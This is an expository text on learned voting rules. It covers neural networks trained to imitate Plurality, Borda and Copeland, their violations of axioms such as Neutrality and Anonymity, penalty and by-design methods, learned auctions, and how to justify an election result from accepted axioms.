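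In theory, a large enough network can learn any voting rule from enough examples. In *Learning to Elect*, Anil and Bao (2021) used networks with about 10 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and trained most of the networks on about 20 million simulated elections each. The networks copied Plurality almost perfectly and Borda with up to 99 percent accuracy, but reached only 81 to 83 percent on Copeland. On elections sampled from three real datasets, every network matched every rule at least 96 percent of the time.

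Anil and Bao left out tied elections for most voting rules, which made the task easier. They warned against relying on networks trained to copy these rules before someone has analysed their worst cases. They did not check whether the networks obeyed the axioms of the rules they copied.

### Turning ballots into numbers

Neural networks work only with numbers, so Hornischer and Terzopoulou had to write each preference profile as a list of numbers and read the output as a set of winners.

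The networks receive each alternative as a row of zeros with a single 1. With three alternatives, a is 100, b is 010 and c is 001, so the ballot bca becomes 010 001 100. The networks accept up to 77 voters and seven alternatives, so the input has 77 × 7 × 7 = 3,773 numbers. In smaller elections, zeros fill the unused places.

The network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each alternative, and every alternative above 0.5 wins. For example, if a, b and c get 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, a and b tie. A network could put every alternative below 0.5, leaving no winner, but this almost never happened.

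Hornischer and Terzopoulou compared three kinds of network:

- A multi-layer perceptron, the standard design, reads the 3,773 numbers as one long list. Each voter has separate places in the list with separate weights, so nothing in the design makes the network treat voter 1 like voter 2.
- A convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, reads the profile as a picture in which each voter is a column and each alternative a colour. It moves small windows across the picture. One window covers five successive places on a single ballot, and another covers the same place on five neighbouring ballots.
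- A word-embedding classifier reads each ranking as a word and the whole profile as a sentence. It converts each ranking into 200 numbers, averages these over all voters and picks the winners from the average. An average does not depend on the order of the voters, so this network satisfies Anonymity by design.

None of these designs guarantees equal treatment of the alternatives. The word-embedding classifier, for instance, learns one set of numbers for the ranking abc and another for bac, and the two sets need not mirror each other.

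### Accurate copies that violate Neutrality

Hornischer and Terzopoulou produced the correct answers by applying Plurality, Borda and Copeland to simulated elections. They generated the ballots in four ways. Under "impartial culture", every ranking is equally likely for every voter. In the Mallows model, rankings closer to a reference ranking are more likely. In the urn model, each ranking drawn becomes more likely for later voters. In the Euclidean model, voters and alternatives are random points on a plane, and voters prefer closer alternatives. They trained each network on three million elections of varying size.

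They then measured accuracy, mainly as the share of new elections in which a network output exactly the right set of winners. They also measured a satisfaction rate for each axiom, which is the share of sampled profiles where the axiom applied that the network satisfied it on, using 400 profiles per axiom. To test Neutrality on a profile, they renamed the alternatives in 50 random ways and checked that the winners' names changed accordingly. For Anonymity, they reordered the voters 50 times. A single mismatch in either test counted as a violation.

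The word-embedding classifier trained on Plurality was 95.4 percent accurate, 4.6 points below Plurality itself. But it violated Neutrality, which Plurality never does, in 19.5 percent of the 400 profiles. Chance could move that figure by about four points either way, far too little to explain the gap. Neutrality losses were large and accuracy losses small across all three rules, all three network designs and all four kinds of ballots. The perceptron and the convolutional network also had large Anonymity losses, though these were usually smaller than their Neutrality losses.

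Hornischer and Terzopoulou see this last pattern as an inherent bias in how networks handle a conflict between Anonymity and Neutrality. That is doubtful, because the two axioms conflict only for rules that must always choose a single winner. These networks can output ties, and the rules they were copying satisfy both axioms.

The networks did better on the other axioms. They always satisfied Pareto, but this was an easy test. An alternative that every voter ranks below the same rival has no first places, so a network that copies Plurality would elect it only by making a large error. Under impartial culture, most of the elections that tested Pareto must also have had very few voters, because the chance that even ten voters all agree about a given pair of alternatives is only about 1 in 500.

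Some networks satisfied an axiom more often than the rule they had learned from did. One network satisfied Condorcet in 79.75 percent of the profiles, against 73.25 percent for the rule. Unless the difference is sampling error, the network must have chosen different winners from the rule in some profiles. The networks of Burka and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. Borda elects the Condorcet winner more often than Plurality does, so a network trained on Plurality would satisfy Condorcet more often than Plurality if its errors tended to match Borda's choices.

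### How demanding the Neutrality test is

Hornischer and Terzopoulou acknowledge that one could also find the Neutrality results surprisingly good. A network needs only one correct answer to count as accurate on a profile, but to pass the Neutrality test by copying correctly, it needs 51 correct answers, one for the original profile and one for each of the 50 renamed versions.

If the classifier had a 4.6 percent chance of error on each answer, independently of the others, all 51 answers would be right about 9 percent of the time (0.954<sup>51</sup>). The network would then fail on roughly 91 percent of profiles. That figure is somewhat too high, because the simulated elections had between one and seven alternatives, and three alternatives, for example, can be named in only six ways. Even allowing for the small elections, independent errors would produce failures in about half of the profiles.

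The actual figure of 19.5 percent means that the errors cluster. In most elections the classifier gave matching answers under every naming that Hornischer and Terzopoulou tried, and in the rest its answer depended on the names. Under impartial culture a renamed election is exactly as likely as the original, so the 4.6 percent error rate applies to renamed elections too. Even if all the errors fell in the 19.5 percent of elections where the answers differed, the classifier would be wrong on only about a quarter of the namings there. Those elections may be mostly close ones, in which a small change in an output can move it across the 0.5 threshold.

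Nobody could have predicted any of this from the accuracy figure alone. On the seven ballots from earlier (three abc, two bca and two cba), Plurality elects *a*. If *a* and *c* exchange names on every ballot, Plurality elects *c*. A network that answers *a* and then *b* matches Plurality once but violates Neutrality. A network that answers *b* both times, as Borda would, is less accurate because it never matches Plurality, but it treats the alternatives consistently.

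Extremely high accuracy does limit the violations. A network that copies a neutral rule can fail the test only if at least one of its 51 answers is wrong. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, this can happen in at most 5.1 percent of profiles, however the errors are distributed. With an error rate of 4.6 percent, the same calculation gives a limit above 100 percent, so it does not restrict the violations.

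Even a perfect score would not prove that the network obeys the axiom on every profile, since 77 voters and seven alternatives allow about 10<sup>285</sup> possible profiles. Checking Neutrality in one particular election is much easier. There are only 5,040 ways to assign the names to seven alternatives, and a computer can try them all before anyone announces the result. An equally exhaustive check of Anonymity is infeasible, because 77 voters can be ordered in about 10<sup>113</sup> ways.

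### Training on renamed elections

If a network fails to treat renamed elections alike, an obvious remedy is to add renamed elections to its training data. Hornischer and Terzopoulou tried this in their second experiment, with up to 55 voters and five alternatives. They took elections with known winners, renamed the alternatives on the ballots and in the result, and added these copies to the data. In other runs, they reordered the voters to teach the network Anonymity.

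A network may improve simply by training for longer. To make the comparison fair, they first trained a network on ordinary elections and then duplicated it. They trained one duplicate further on renamed copies of the elections already used, and the other on the same number of newly simulated elections. In another version of the experiment, they mixed new elections and renamed copies throughout training and varied the proportions.

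The renamed copies did not reliably improve Neutrality more than new elections did. Neutrality was almost always worse with the copies for the convolutional network and the word-embedding classifier, and the results were mixed for the perceptron. When Hornischer and Terzopoulou varied the proportion of copies to new elections, Neutrality either hardly changed or, with few exceptions, was best when all the elections were new.

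The copies did reduce the number of new elections needed. With only 10 percent new elections and 90 percent renamed copies, the perceptron and the classifier were nearly as accurate as with new elections alone. With less than 10 percent new elections, both accuracy and Neutrality became poor. No society has held three million elections, so this reduction matters for anyone who works with real records.

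One likely reason for the failure is that the simulated elections had no imbalance between names for renaming to correct. Under impartial culture, *a* wins as often as *b*. The renamed copies also added less variety than new elections would have. Renaming can be essential for other data. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025), a study of rules that elect whole committees, renames the alternatives at random before training. One of its sources of simulated ballots produces the same ranking every time, so without renaming, a network would learn to elect the alternatives at the top of that ranking regardless of the ballots.

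Renaming also presupposes the principle it is meant to teach, because whoever adds the renamed copies has already decided that candidates' names should make no difference. If a society's past elections had favoured incumbents, the copies would contradict the records, and the society would need a reason to prefer Neutrality to its own practice.

### Why copying outcomes does not copy principles

An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of learned voting rules and auctions, call the difference between accuracy and axiom satisfaction the "mimicry-reasoning gap". They offer three possible causes:

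- Many voting rules change their result abruptly when a few ballots change, so small errors near these boundaries produce wrong winners.
- Axioms often restrict only rare profiles, which the training data may not include.
- Axioms compare a rule's results on different profiles, while training corrects the answer to one profile at a time.

Sudden changes in the result would fit the clustering of errors. The best explanation for Hornischer and Terzopoulou's results seems to be that training takes one profile at a time. When a network names the wrong winner in an election whose candidates have been renamed, training corrects that answer but does not compare it with the network's answer to the original election. How rarely a principle applies does not explain the results, because the networks violated Neutrality, which applies to every profile, and satisfied Pareto, which applies to few profiles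 under impartial culture.

The same is true outside voting. A bank might train a model on its loan officers' decisions and also require that an applicant's surname make no difference. This principle concerns pairs of applications that differ only in surname, and real files contain almost none. The model can agree with the officers in 95 percent of cases and still treat the two applications in many such pairs differently. To find out whether it does, the bank would have to change the surnames and rerun the model.

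Accuracy and principle are related. A network that copied Plurality perfectly would satisfy and violate the same axioms as Plurality. The network's violations of Neutrality and Anonymity all come from cases where it copies Plurality imperfectly. But no finite test can show that a network is perfect on 10<sup>285</sup> profiles, so the proof that Plurality is neutral does not carry over to the network.

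Hornischer and Terzopoulou describe their experiment as a test of whether networks are "correct for the right reasons". It can show that a network is not following Plurality, because a correct count of first places does not depend on the names. But a satisfaction rate describes only a network's outputs, so even a perfect score would leave open whether the network counts first places or uses another method that gives the same results.

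Officials could still defend a single result by showing that Plurality gives the same one, but they would have to count the first-place votes to do so, and then they would not need the network. Copying makes more sense for rules that are slow to compute, such as the Kemeny rule, which finds the ranking that agrees best with all the voters' pairwise preferences and elects the alternative at its top. Anil and Bao's best network matched the Kemeny rule in 94 percent of simulated elections. But because the rule is slow to compute, it is also hard to check whether a given election is among the other 6 percent.

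### Larger networks and real elections

Hornischer and Terzopoulou ran all their experiments on a laptop. Their largest network in the first experiment had 1.8 million parameters, and they report their main results for a single random starting point. The size of the losses could well change with more training or a different design. They also trained the word-embedding classifier on Plurality ten times, with up to 55 voters and five alternatives, each time holding out a different tenth of the data for testing. Its accuracy ranged from 95.8 to 99.9 percent. Anil and Bao's larger networks did even better, although without ties. Because fewer errors allow fewer violations, a larger network might satisfy Neutrality much more often on simple rules. Copeland may remain difficult, because Anil and Bao's networks also struggled with it.

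Later researchers have changed the design of the networks more than their size. Pu (2025), in *Voting Theory and Machine Learning*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on the same three rules. It was highly accurate and satisfied the axioms, particularly Anonymity, at rates close to the rules' own. But Pu's method also uses a training objective derived from axioms, so the result does not show what a transformer would learn from outcomes alone.

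Li, Shah and Giusti (2026), in *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, use a network that applies the same calculation to every voter and the same calculation to every candidate, so it satisfies Anonymity and Neutrality by design. They trained it on elections with at most 50 voters and 10 candidates and tested it with 100 voters and 20 candidates. It reproduced Borda's results perfectly and Plurality's with 92 percent accuracy. Although the tests are not directly comparable, it made more errors on Plurality than the word-embedding classifier. It still cannot violate Neutrality, which suggests that a network's design matters more for this axiom than a few points of accuracy.

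None of these experiments shows how a network would behave when trained on the records of a real institution. Hornischer and Terzopoulou's axiom tests used profiles from the same source as the training data, although An and Du describe the tests as involving a change in the kind of elections. In practice, new candidates stand, groups of voters form and opinions shift. An and Du list how to preserve axioms through such changes as an open problem. Anil and Bao found with real ballots that a network can remain accurate when the source of the data changes, but they did not measure whether it still satisfies Neutrality.

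Real records would also be much smaller and less balanced than the simulated ones. A society with a few hundred past elections is closer to the setting Burka and colleagues studied, where networks trained on Plurality behaved more like Borda. If the candidate listed first was usually the incumbent and usually won, a network could learn to favour whoever is listed first. It would then match past results well for a reason nobody in the society would accept.

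## Building principles into a learned rule

Networks trained to copy Plurality, Borda and Copeland did not reliably learn the principles that those rules satisfy. Developers can instead work on a principle directly by penalising violations during training, choosing a design that makes violations impossible, or training a network first and then trying to prove that it complies. These methods justify quite different claims by the system's operator.

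### Penalties for breaking an axiom

Training changes a network's parameters in small steps that reduce a number called the loss. The rate at which the network satisfies an axiom makes a poor loss, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every winner, and therefore the rate, the same, which gives no information about which change would help. For several axioms, Hornischer and Terzopoulou therefore wrote losses that vary smoothly with the network's outputs.

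For Anonymity, they reorder the voters of a profile P at random N times and compare the outputs:

L<sub>Anonymity</sub>(P) = (1/N) × Σ<sub>r = 1…N</sub> KL( f(P), f(P<sub>r</sub>) )

Here P<sub>r</sub> is the profile after the r-th reordering, and f(P) is the network's output for P. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical.

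For Pareto, they add up the outputs of alternatives that ought to lose:

L<sub>Pareto</sub>(P) = Σ s<sub>y</sub>(P), over all pairs x, y such that every voter ranks x above y

Here s<sub>y</sub>(P) is the network's output for y, between 0 and 1. On the ballots abc and bac, both voters rank *a* above *c* and *b* above *c*, so the output for *c* counts twice. An output of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.4, and 0.7 gives 1.4. Since an alternative needs an output above 0.5 to win, any loss below 0.5 means the network satisfies Pareto on that profile.

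The Anonymity loss is less closely tied to its axiom. Suppose that reordering the voters lowers the output for *a* from 0.51 to 0.49. The divergence for this output is only about 0.0008, yet *a* stops winning. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the result unchanged, but the divergence is nearly 300 times as large. Training can therefore greatly reduce the loss and still leave the results of close elections dependent on the order of the voters.

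The Condorcet loss measures how far the output is from electing the Condorcet winner alone. The Independence loss compares the outputs for two alternatives before and after the rankings on each ballot are shuffled, with those two kept in the same order. Hornischer and Terzopoulou also penalise outputs that name no winner, because a network could otherwise satisfy Pareto by never electing anyone.

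A perceptron trained on all these losses together obeyed Pareto in every test profile but Anonymity in only 77.8 percent of them. Its operator could say that the developers discouraged unequal treatment of voters and that reordering the ballots made no difference in about 78 percent of simulated elections, but not that the system treats voters equally.

Li and colleagues penalized a network for violating monotonicity, the principle that extra support never hurts a candidate. The network outputs each candidate's probability of winning, and the penalty applies when a slightly higher score from some voter would lower that probability. They tested the penalty on a network learning the single transferable vote, a rule that can violate monotonicity. The penalty fell to a low level, and the network was no less accurate. But the same kind of network, trained without the penalty, matched this rule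 in only about half of their larger test elections, so they had hardly produced a monotonic version of it. The penalty also covers only small changes to the training ballots.

### Principles that hold by design

Li and colleagues prove that their network satisfies Anonymity and Neutrality. It represents an election as a graph with a node for each voter and each candidate. A line connects every voter to every candidate and carries the voter's score for that candidate. Each node updates its numbers several times. In each update, it combines what it receives from its neighbours in a way that ignores their order, such as a sum, and then applies the same formula as every other node. Reordering the voters therefore changes nothing at the candidates' nodes (Anonymity), and exchanging two candidates exchanges their results (Neutrality).

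This argument holds for any parameter values, so the operator can claim equal treatment in every possible election, including kinds that nobody has tested. But the guarantee is little evidence that the results are good, because a network with random parameters would satisfy both axioms, and so would a rule that declares every election a tie.

A learned rule can also be designed to satisfy the Condorcet axiom. Li and colleagues suggest letting the network choose only from the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group head to head. On the seven ballots from earlier, *b* beats both rivals, so the Smith set contains only *b*, and *b* wins whatever the network computes. The operator can then justify the result by the head-to-head contests alone. The network affects the result only when there is no Condorcet winner, and in those elections the axiom does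 not require any particular winner.

Developers can also make an existing network neutral by averaging its outputs over every way of naming the alternatives. Suppose a network gives each alternative a raw score, and a score above zero wins, which is equivalent to an output above 0.5. In an election between two options, it scores *a* at 0.4 and *b* at -0.2, so *a* wins. The developers then swap the labels on all ballots and run the network again. This time it scores the label *a* at 0.6 and the label *b* at -1.0. But the label *a* now belongs to the original *b*, so the scores have to be swapped back before averaging:

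| | Original *a* | Original *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.4 | -0.2 |
| Swapped labels | -1.0 | 0.6 |
| Average | -0.3 | 0.2 |

Averaging the two runs changes the winner from *a* to *b*. The network scored the label *a* higher in both runs, and averaging cancels this bias because each option carries each label once. If the ballots had arrived with the labels already swapped, the same two runs would have happened in the opposite order and the same option would have won, which proves Neutrality. Option *b* won only because the label *a* had a bigger advantage when *b* carried it, which does not show that *b* deserved to win.

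Averaging can even leave an election without a winner when each run has one. If the second run had scored label *a* at 0.1 and label *b* at -0.8, the averages would be -0.2 for the original *a* and -0.05 for the original *b*, so neither would win.

Five alternatives can be named in 120 ways, and Hornischer and Terzopoulou ran all of them. Voters can be ordered in far too many ways to do the same, so for the perceptron and the convolutional network, they averaged over 120 random combinations of 12 namings and 10 voter orders each. The perceptron then satisfied Anonymity in 89.8 percent of profiles and Neutrality in 86.8 percent. These rates are higher than without averaging, but they fall short of a guarantee. The word-embedding classifier needs only the 120 namings because it already ignores the order of the voters.

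### Learning a rule from axioms alone

In their third experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained the networks only to reduce the axiom losses, without any example winners. They generated three million elections for each network, with up to 55 voters and five alternatives. For the word-embedding classifier, they used only the Condorcet and Pareto losses and the penalty for naming no winner. They then compared the networks with 16 known rules, including Stable Voting, a recent rule that resolves majority cycles partly by discarding the narrowest majorities in them.

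The table gives satisfaction rates in percent for elections in which every ranking is equally likely. All the rules and networks in it satisfied Pareto in every test.

| | Anonymity | Neutrality | Condorcet | Independence | Mean, with Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Voting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43.0 | 88.6 |
| Classifier, averaged over namings | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 41.2 | 87.6 |
| Borda | 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 37.2 | 86.5 |
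| Plurality | 100 | 100 | 80.2 | 28.5 | 81.8 |
| Classifier, no averaging | 100 | 72.5 | 94.2 | 41.8 | 81.7 |
| Perceptron, no averaging | 77.8 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 39.5 | 77.1 |

The averaged classifier scores 10.5 points higher than the plain perceptron. Almost nine tenths of this difference comes from Anonymity and Neutrality, which the classifier satisfies because of its design and the averaging rather than its training. Training on the axioms still helped, since the classifier came close to the best known rules without any examples of good winners.

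By Arrow's theorem, no rule could have scored 100 percent on every principle. Elections with only two alternatives inflate the Independence scores, because no rule can violate Independence in them. Hornischer and Terzopoulou drew the number of alternatives at random, so roughly a quarter of the elections that tested Independence must have had only two. Plurality's 28.5 percent is therefore barely above the minimum. In elections with three or more alternatives, the averaged classifier satisfied Independence only about a fifth of the time.

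The classifier and Stable Voting performed too similarly to say which is better. When Hornischer and Terzopoulou repeated the tests five times, the classifier averaged 88.5 percent and Stable Voting 88.1. The classifier also scored higher on ballots from the Euclidean model, but Stable Voting scored higher on ballots from the Mallows and urn models.

Taking a mean also involves an unstated choice about how much each axiom matters. In the repeated tests, the classifier satisfied Independence more often than Stable Voting did (45.9 percent against 40.5), but Condorcet less often (96.8 percent against 100). If Condorcet counts twice as much as each of the other axioms, Stable Voting has the higher mean, 90.1 percent against 89.9. An and Du list an open problem: who should choose the axioms and their weights when a rule is learned, and how others could contest the choice.

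Further training showed the same trade-off. In a separate test, 20,000 more steps raised the classifier's Condorcet rate from 97.5 to 100 percent but lowered its Independence rate from 46 to 38.5 percent. The Independence rate fell further in later rounds, and was 31.8 percent even after a final round that included the Independence loss. Penalizing violations of an axiom therefore does not even guarantee that a classifier will satisfy it more often.

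Hornischer and Terzopoulou compared the classifier's winners with those of known voting rules in 10,000 simulated elections, and no rule matched it in all of them. The closest was Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. The classifier disagreed with Black's rule in 9 percent of elections, though in those elections it may have picked the same winner as another rule, such as Borda.

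### Committees with few violations

Joshua Caiata, Ben Armstrong and Kate Larson put the principles into the answers used for training. In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, they simulated elections in which 50 voters choose a committee of fixed size from five to seven alternatives. For each election, they checked every possible committee against 13 axioms and recorded the one that violated the fewest. They then trained networks to predict these committees from summaries of the ballots, such as how many voters prefer each alternative to each of the others.

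They measured a violation rate, which is the share of all axiom-election pairs in which the axiom is violated. Unlike Hornischer and Terzopoulou's satisfaction rate, it also counts elections to which an axiom does not apply and so cannot be violated. This keeps the rate low, even for committees picked at random.

The table shows the percentage of violations in elections with seven candidates, averaged over several kinds of ballots and all committee sizes. The Condorcet axiom for committees requires that, if possible, every member beats every non-member head to head. Solid Coalitions requires a seat for any candidate whom a large enough group ranks first. With 50 voters and five seats, for example, ten voters are enough.

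| | All 13 axioms | Condorcet | Solid Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee with fewest violations | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Network | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Borda | 2.1 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| Single transferable vote | 4.8 | 44.2 | 0 |
| Random committee | 23.7 | 84.5 | 25.2 |

The network had the lowest overall violation rate of any rule tested. In 100 elections it would commit about 22 violations, compared with 27 for Borda and 12 for the best possible committees. Its advantage comes mostly from the Condorcet axiom, which protects majorities. It did worse than Borda on Solid Coalitions and on two other axioms that protect sizeable groups. A minority that wants its own representative would have reason to prefer Borda, or better still the single transferable vote, which has a much higher overall violation rate but never violates Solid Coalitions.

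Caiata and colleagues also trained networks on only six of the axioms, because a committee that satisfies all six normally satisfies the other seven too. These networks violated the six axioms at a rate of 6.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent for the networks trained on all 13. Including the seven logically weaker axioms apparently helped training, perhaps because they still distinguish better committees from worse ones when no committee satisfies all six.

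On real ballots, the networks violated the axioms 10.2 percent of the time, compared with 30.3 percent for random committees. The networks' rate was six times their rate in the simulations, although random committees also had a higher rate on real ballots. The simulated figure describes simulated voters, so it does not give an operator the rate for a real election.

Caiata and colleagues deliberately chose 13 axioms that each concern one set of ballots and one committee. This ruled out Anonymity, Neutrality and Independence, which compare results across elections. But single-election axioms are better suited to justification, because anyone can check them against the actual result. With three seats and seven alternatives, there are only 35 possible committees. An election office could examine all of them without a network and justify its choice by showing that no other committee violates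 fewer of the 13 axioms. A network becomes useful only when there are too many committees to search, and then nobody can easily tell how much worse its choice is than the best possible committee.

Caiata and colleagues also looked for a readable alternative by having a program adjust the points that Borda gives for each place on a ballot. For three seats, the adjusted points lowered the overall violation rate from 2.2 to 1.8 percent, and they beat or matched Borda for every other committee size. Voters could read such a rule on a single line, though the choice of points would still need defending.

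### Regret in learned auctions

Researchers have gone furthest in verifying trained networks in auction design. An auction is strategyproof if bidders can never gain by misstating what the items are worth to them. For example, a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, is strategyproof. In 1981, Roger Myerson worked out which strategyproof auction earns the most from a single item, but in 2020 the answer was still unknown even for two bidders and two items.

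In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017), Paul Dütting and colleagues trained networks to design such auctions. Their most general network, RegretNet, takes in the bids and outputs who gets each item and what everyone pays. Training rewards revenue and penalises regret, the most that a bidder could gain by lying:

regret<sub>i</sub>(v) = max over b<sub>i</sub> of u<sub>i</sub>(b<sub>i</sub>, v<sub>-i</sub>) - u<sub>i</sub>(v<sub>i</sub>, v<sub>-i</sub>)

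Here v<sub>i</sub> is what the items are really worth to bidder i, b<sub>i</sub> is any bid i could make, and v<sub>-i</sub> stands for the other bidders' valuations. The utility u<sub>i</sub> is the value of what bidder i receives minus the payment. If an honest bid would give a bidder a utility of 0.20 and the best false bid would give 0.25, the regret is 0.05. As *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) explains, the developers' settings control how training trades revenue against regret, so they influence how much bidders can gain by lying.

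To estimate regret, a program starts with a bid and improves it in small steps. Any profitable lie it finds is real, but it may miss a better one, so it can underestimate regret but not overestimate it. In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) measured this error by altering RegretNet so that they could write it exactly as linear constraints and yes-or-no choices. A solver can then find the most profitable lie for a given set of valuations and prove that no other lie earns more.

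The step-by-step search measured an average regret of 0.014 in one network for auctions with one bidder and two items, each worth between 0 and 1, while the solver found 0.019. Across the small auctions tested, the search generally found only 60 to 80 percent of the true average regret. The one-bidder network could earn 0.593 on average, more than the 0.55 earned by the best strategyproof auction for that case, only because it was not strategyproof.

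Even the true average can be misleading, because most regrets were tiny but in a few cases a bidder could have gained about 0.1. Curry and colleagues point out that some bidders may be better able than others to exploit such opportunities. In Boston, some parents improved their children's school places by misreporting their preferences while others did not, and the city replaced the system with a strategyproof one.

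A certificate from the solver covers only one bidder and one set of valuations. If the bids in an actual auction are honest, the operator can use the certificate to tell a bidder exactly how much they could have gained by bidding differently. Certificates take much longer to compute as the number of items grows. With two bidders, the average time per certificate rose from about 5 seconds for two items to 161 seconds for three.

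Dütting and colleagues' RochetNet is strategyproof by construction. It works for a single bidder and learns a menu of options, each with a price. Suppose the menu offers nothing for 0, the first item for 0.6, or both items for 0.9. For a bidder who values the items at 0.5 and 0.6, these options are worth 0, -0.1 and 0.2 after subtracting the price. The auction picks the best option according to the bid, so an honest bidder gets both items. A false bid can only change which option the bidder gets, and no other option on the menu is worth more to them. This holds for any prices, so the operator can promise every bidder that they cannot gain by lying.

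Even with this guarantee, RochetNet matched the known optimal auctions more closely than RegretNet did in the cases that Dütting and colleagues tested, and it trained much faster. Its main limitation is that it handles only one bidder. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) extends the approach to several bidders. Its network learns which allocations to consider and how much weight to give each bidder, and a fixed formula then sets the payments so that no bidder can gain by lying. This design again narrows the range of possible auctions.

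A theorem by Allan Gibbard shows that when three or more alternatives can win, every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting. Li and colleagues therefore trained their voting network against a second network that learned to misreport on behalf of some voters. This often made the rule more resistant to misreporting, but not reliably when those voters knew what the result would be if everyone were honest. Voting rules can satisfy other axioms, such as Neutrality, but An and Du still list certifying that a trained rule does so as an open problem.

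### From a satisfaction rate to a single outcome

Suppose a town adopts the averaged classifier and a losing candidate asks why she lost. The town replies that its rule satisfies the axioms 87.6 percent of the time. This figure describes simulated elections and is not the probability that the town elected the right person.

The town can check the actual ballots for violations of Condorcet and Pareto, so it does not need the rule's violation rate. If the losing candidate beat every rival head to head, the result violates Condorcet, and the town cannot answer her complaint by saying that such violations are rare. If the winner beat every rival, Condorcet supports the result, even if the rule usually violates the axiom.

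The axioms may also fail to settle a particular election. Hornischer and Terzopoulou give an example with eight voters, whose ballots are abedc, ebdac, dbcea, acbed, ebcad, baecd, eacdb and abdec. The averaged classifier elects *a*, with an output of 0.51 against 0.49 for *b*, while Borda, Copeland, Black's rule and Stable Voting all elect *b*. No alternative beats every rival, so the Condorcet axiom does not apply, and no alternative is unanimously ranked below another, so the Pareto axiom excludes none.

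Hornischer and Terzopoulou find the choice of *a* intuitively plausible because three voters rank it first and two rank it second. But one voter ranks *b* first and five rank it second, so *b* is in the top two on more ballots. It also beats three rivals head to head, while *a* beats only two, and *a* and *b* tie with each other.

Even if a network satisfied Anonymity, Neutrality, Condorcet and Pareto in every election, that would not determine which candidate should win here. Black's rule satisfies all four axioms in every election, and here it elects *b*. Another rule also elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, but otherwise gives 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0 points for the five places on a ballot. It satisfies the same four axioms in every election, but here it elects *a*, with 34 points against 31 for *e* and 30 for *b*. A network's record of satisfying these axioms therefore gives no reason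 to prefer one of these winners to the other.

A defender of the network could reply that this asks too much. People accept Plurality's results even though its mean satisfaction rate is only 81.8 percent, and nobody expects a separate argument for each winner. Perhaps a town's results are justified if it chose its rule in advance, for good reasons and without knowing whom the rule would favour. This is a reasonable argument for adopting a rule, and satisfaction rates are relevant to it. It also gives the losers a reason to accept a result they dislike, if the town did choose the rule that way.

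But the argument supports *a* only as the winner under the adopted rule. If the town had adopted Black's rule, the same argument would have supported *b* equally well. Under Plurality, the town could at least add that more voters ranked the winner first than any other option. With the classifier, it can add only an output of 0.51, which nobody can weigh against the case for *b*. To defend *a* on its merits, the town would have to derive that result from principles its voters accept, and Anonymity, Neutrality, Condorcet and Pareto are not enough to derive it.

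## Deriving one outcome from accepted principles

One way to defend an outcome is to show that principles the voters accept rule out every other. In the earlier example with the ballots abc and bac, Pareto, Anonymity and Neutrality together required a tie between *a* and *b*. Boixel and Endriss precisely defined such arguments and wrote a program that searches for them. The program needs only the ballots, the axioms and a proposed result, so anyone could use the same method on a neural network's result.

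### Three ballots and three principles

Suppose two voters submit the ballot abc and a third submits cba. Boixel and Endriss justify electing *a* by asking what should happen if only some of the voters voted.

| Ballots | Axiom | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| abc | Faithfulness | *a* |
| abc, cba | Cancellation | *a*, *b* and *c* |
| abc, abc, cba | Reinforcement | *a* |

If one of the abc voters were alone, Faithfulness would require that voter's favourite, *a*, to win. The other two voters have opposite rankings, so every head-to-head contest is tied one to one, and Cancellation requires all three alternatives to win. Only *a* wins in both groups, so Reinforcement requires *a* to be the only winner when the groups vote together.

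The two smaller elections are hypothetical. Any voting rule that satisfies the three axioms must elect *a*. Borda is one such rule, and it gives *a* 4 points, *b* 3 and *c* 2. Someone who wants *b* to win has to reject at least one of the axioms.

### Four conditions for a justification

Boixel and Endriss start from a corpus, which is a list of axioms that the audience is willing to accept. To justify a set of winners, one has to supply a normative basis, which is a set of axioms, and a set of instances of those axioms. In the example, the normative basis consists of Faithfulness, Cancellation and Reinforcement, and each row of the table uses one instance. There are four conditions:

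- Explanatoriness: every voting rule that satisfies the instances elects exactly the proposed winners on the actual ballots, and this stops being true if any instance is left out.
- Relevance: every instance comes from an axiom in the normative basis.
- Adequacy: every axiom in the normative basis belongs to the corpus.
- Nontriviality: at least one voting rule satisfies all the axioms in the normative basis.

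The example meets the first condition because each row is needed. Without the Cancellation instance, for example, a rule could elect *b* alone on the two opposed ballots. The two groups would then have no winner in common, so Reinforcement would not apply and the rule could elect anyone on the full set of ballots.

Adequacy prevents an official from relying on a principle that the audience never accepted, but it does not test whether the audience was right to accept the principles it did.

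Nontriviality is needed because contradictory axioms would otherwise justify any outcome. If no voting rule satisfies a set of axioms, it is vacuously true that every rule satisfying them elects *a*, and also that every such rule elects *b*. The earlier nine-voter example showed that no rule satisfies Anonymity, Neutrality, Condorcet and Reinforcement together. In the three-voter case, Borda satisfies the axioms, so nontriviality holds.

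Boixel and Endriss call the set of instances the "explanation". It explains why the axioms require a result, but does not describe how anyone reached it. *Abductive and Contrastive Explanations* (2024) instead explains the results of a given scoring rule, such as Borda. That helps a voter who accepts the rule and wants to know why it elected *a*, but not one who asks why the town should use Borda.

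### Why one normative basis cannot justify two results

An official who could derive both *a* and *b* from the same axioms would not be bound by them. Boixel and Endriss prove that this cannot happen:

1. Suppose one normative basis justifies both the result X and the result Y for the same ballots, each through its own set of instances.
2. By nontriviality, at least one voting rule satisfies the whole basis. Call it F.
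3. By relevance, all the instances in both sets come from the basis, so F satisfies them too.
4. By explanatoriness, every rule that satisfies the instances for X returns X on these ballots, and every rule that satisfies the instances for Y returns Y. F therefore returns both.
5. A voting rule returns only one set of winners for each profile, so X and Y must be the same.

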